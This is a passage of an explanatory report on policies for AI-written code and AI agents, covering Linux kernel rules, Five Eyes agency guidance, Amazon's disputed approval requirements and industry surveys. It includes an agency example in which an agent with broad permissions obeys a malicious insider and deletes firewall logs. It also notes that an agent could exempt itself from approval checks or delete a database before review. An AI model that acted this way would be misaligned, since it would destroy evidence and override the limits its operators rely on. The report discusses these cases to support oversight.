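The Linux kernel is a good test of any policy on AI-written code, because a flaw in it can affect everything else on the machine. Contributors may use AI, but according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human can add the "Signed-off-by" line that every contribution needs. That person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. By adding the line, the submitter formally certifies the right to contribute the code under the project's licence, but not that the code is secure, so the kernel still depends on its maintainers' reviews.

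The same document has stricter instructions for AI assistants that look for bugs. For any nontrivial bug, the assistant must try to write a program that demonstrates it. It must say what it could not test, and it must never send anything to the maintainers itself. The kernel's developers introduced these rules because unverified reports were wasting the maintainers' time.

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* covers older tools as well as AI. Contributors should disclose which tools they used and be able to defend everything they submit. Each maintainer can treat a generated contribution like any other, ask for extra testing or reject it outright. The more of a change a tool generated, the more scrutiny the contributor should expect.

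Under the Linux kernel's policy, the submitter is as responsible for AI-written code as for any other code, but a maintainer may demand more evidence for it. Dave Hansen, who wrote the guidelines, insisted in the change record (Linux kernel, 2026) that they contain "no new or unique rules".

Even the disclosure rule was controversial. Gilbert (2025) proposed on a kernel mailing list that contributors be required to disclose automatically generated code. Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that the kernel had long accepted automatically formatted code and generated tests without requiring disclosure. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the maintainers later agreed on disclosure and human accountability. Sasha Levin offered to write the policy down but did not commit to enforcing it, according to the same article.

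### National cyber agencies

Government security agencies have been more willing to treat AI as a special case, especially when it acts without supervision. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access.

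The guidance covers what agents do and sets no separate standard for the code they write. Organisations should classify an agent's actions by likely harm, probability and reversibility, and require a person's approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt itself. The agencies also recommend giving the agent credentials only when it needs them.

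In one of their examples, which is close to the importer's situation, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence because its permissions allow it to. A perfect review of the agent's code would not have prevented this.

Taken literally, the low-risk rule would keep agents off production servers. But much of the document explains how to approve and monitor high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk tasks. Like NIST, the agencies want companies to manage AI within their existing security frameworks, though they add rules for agents.

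Guidance on AI-written code itself is less detailed. The French and German cyber agencies published joint recommendations on coding assistants in October 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted German-French Recommendations for the use of AI programming assistants*, the agencies advise companies to analyse the risks, invest in quality assurance and check the generated code. This is ordinary good practice with more emphasis on checking.

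Britain's National Cyber Security Centre places some of the responsibility on the companies that make AI coding tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, argued in March 2026 that these companies should train their models from the outset not to introduce vulnerabilities. Horne also saw an opportunity, since software written by people is already "consistently vulnerable". The agency has also considered technical limits on what AI-written code can do if it turns out to be unsafe. Computer Weekly reports that these limits could be tighter than those on even the most secure software of the past.

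### Did Amazon require senior approval?

Companies can require an extra human sign-off, set stricter rules for their most important systems, or use an automated gate that blocks a change until it passes certain checks. Amazon's case shows how hard it is for outsiders to find out what a company actually requires.

In March 2026, The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon would require a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level engineers, after several failures of its shopping website. An internal briefing had linked a series of incidents to such changes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the failures, and that the later version no longer included the reference to AI.

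Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal page. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

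The reported rule is disputed, so it is not reliable evidence of established practice. There is better evidence for a narrower plan. Roytburg reports that CNBC obtained internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of its shop. Extra checks on critical systems would be consistent with Amazon's denial if they did not impose a new approval rule on users of AI tools.

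Amazon does acknowledge a separate rule, introduced after the Kiro incident, that requires peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

Requiring senior engineers to approve AI-written code would not have prevented the one incident that Amazon links to AI, because the engineer was following AI advice and no AI-written code was involved. Requiring them to review all changes to critical systems might have prevented it. Either kind of review would work only if the senior engineers had time to read what they approved.

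Other companies have built automated gates, such as Replit's check on database changes and the AI reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Surveys of practice

The surveys suggest that many companies fall well short of NIST's assumption that somebody evaluates all code before use. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies. The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. In the previous six months, 81% of their organisations had experienced a failure or outage linked to AI coding tools.

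The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging tools and benefits if customers worry about code they don't understand. The leaders surveyed worked on complex, critical software, so the results may not apply to simpler systems. The 81% also doesn't show that AI made outages more common, since large companies had outages before they used AI and now use it for much of their code.

Checkmarx, which sells code scanners and so has a commercial interest in the result, found that 75% of firms sometimes or frequently release code they know is vulnerable, according to SC Media UK. If the figure is roughly right, many companies find flaws and release the code anyway, so another check would change little unless somebody had the authority to stop the release.

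### Should AI-written code have its own rules?

The best argument for a single standard is that a flaw does the same damage whoever wrote it. An attacker can use a hostile archive to exploit a flaw in the importer whether a person or an agent wrote the code. For the same reason, DO-178C sets a program's level by the effect of a failure. A stricter rule for AI-written code could also lead people to think that human-written code needs less checking, which the record of human programmers does not support.

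It is also hard to say what counts as AI-written. The kernel's guidelines cover a file that an assistant generated and a person then cleaned up, but not simple automatic completion. Many changes fall between the two. If the AI label brings extra work, contributors have a reason to leave it off, and maintainers often can't tell when they do.

Supporters of special rules reply that existing standards rely on habits that AI has changed. Sonar's *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI* argues that NIST designed its framework for developers writing the code. Agents now produce more code than people can review, and a model cannot reliably certify its own work. Sonar wants the framework to require independent, automated checks. It sells such checks, but the volume problem is real. Developers without that commercial interest also told Wu, Wermke and colleagues that line-by-line review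 could not keep up.

There may also be nobody who understands the code. A developer who writes an importer by hand can usually explain to a reviewer why each check is there, but one who accepts 2,000 generated lines may not be able to. The kernel project therefore requires submitters to understand and defend what they send, while holding the code to the same technical standard as any other. This requirement would be just as reasonable for code copied from a website.

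For deployed programs, one demanding standard for all code seems better, provided that companies apply it. Most of the concerns about AI would then be reasons to enforce that standard. If 35% of the generated code goes live before anyone fully understands it, the immediate problem is that companies aren't doing the evaluation NIST assumes they do.

When an agent writes and runs commands during a task, there may be no submitter and no time for a review. A rule that a human must sign off each contribution gives little protection if a command can delete a database before anyone reviews it. The agencies therefore have good reason to set separate limits on what agents may do alone.

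The aviation standard DO-178C also offers a precedent for code generators. Developers must show that a generator is trustworthy only if they want to skip some of the checks they would do on handwritten code. For the most critical software, this takes about as much work as meeting Level A itself. A coding agent would probably fail such an assessment today, because its output varies and nobody has a complete specification of what it should do. If so, its developers' claims about reliability would not excuse the importer from any of the usual checks.
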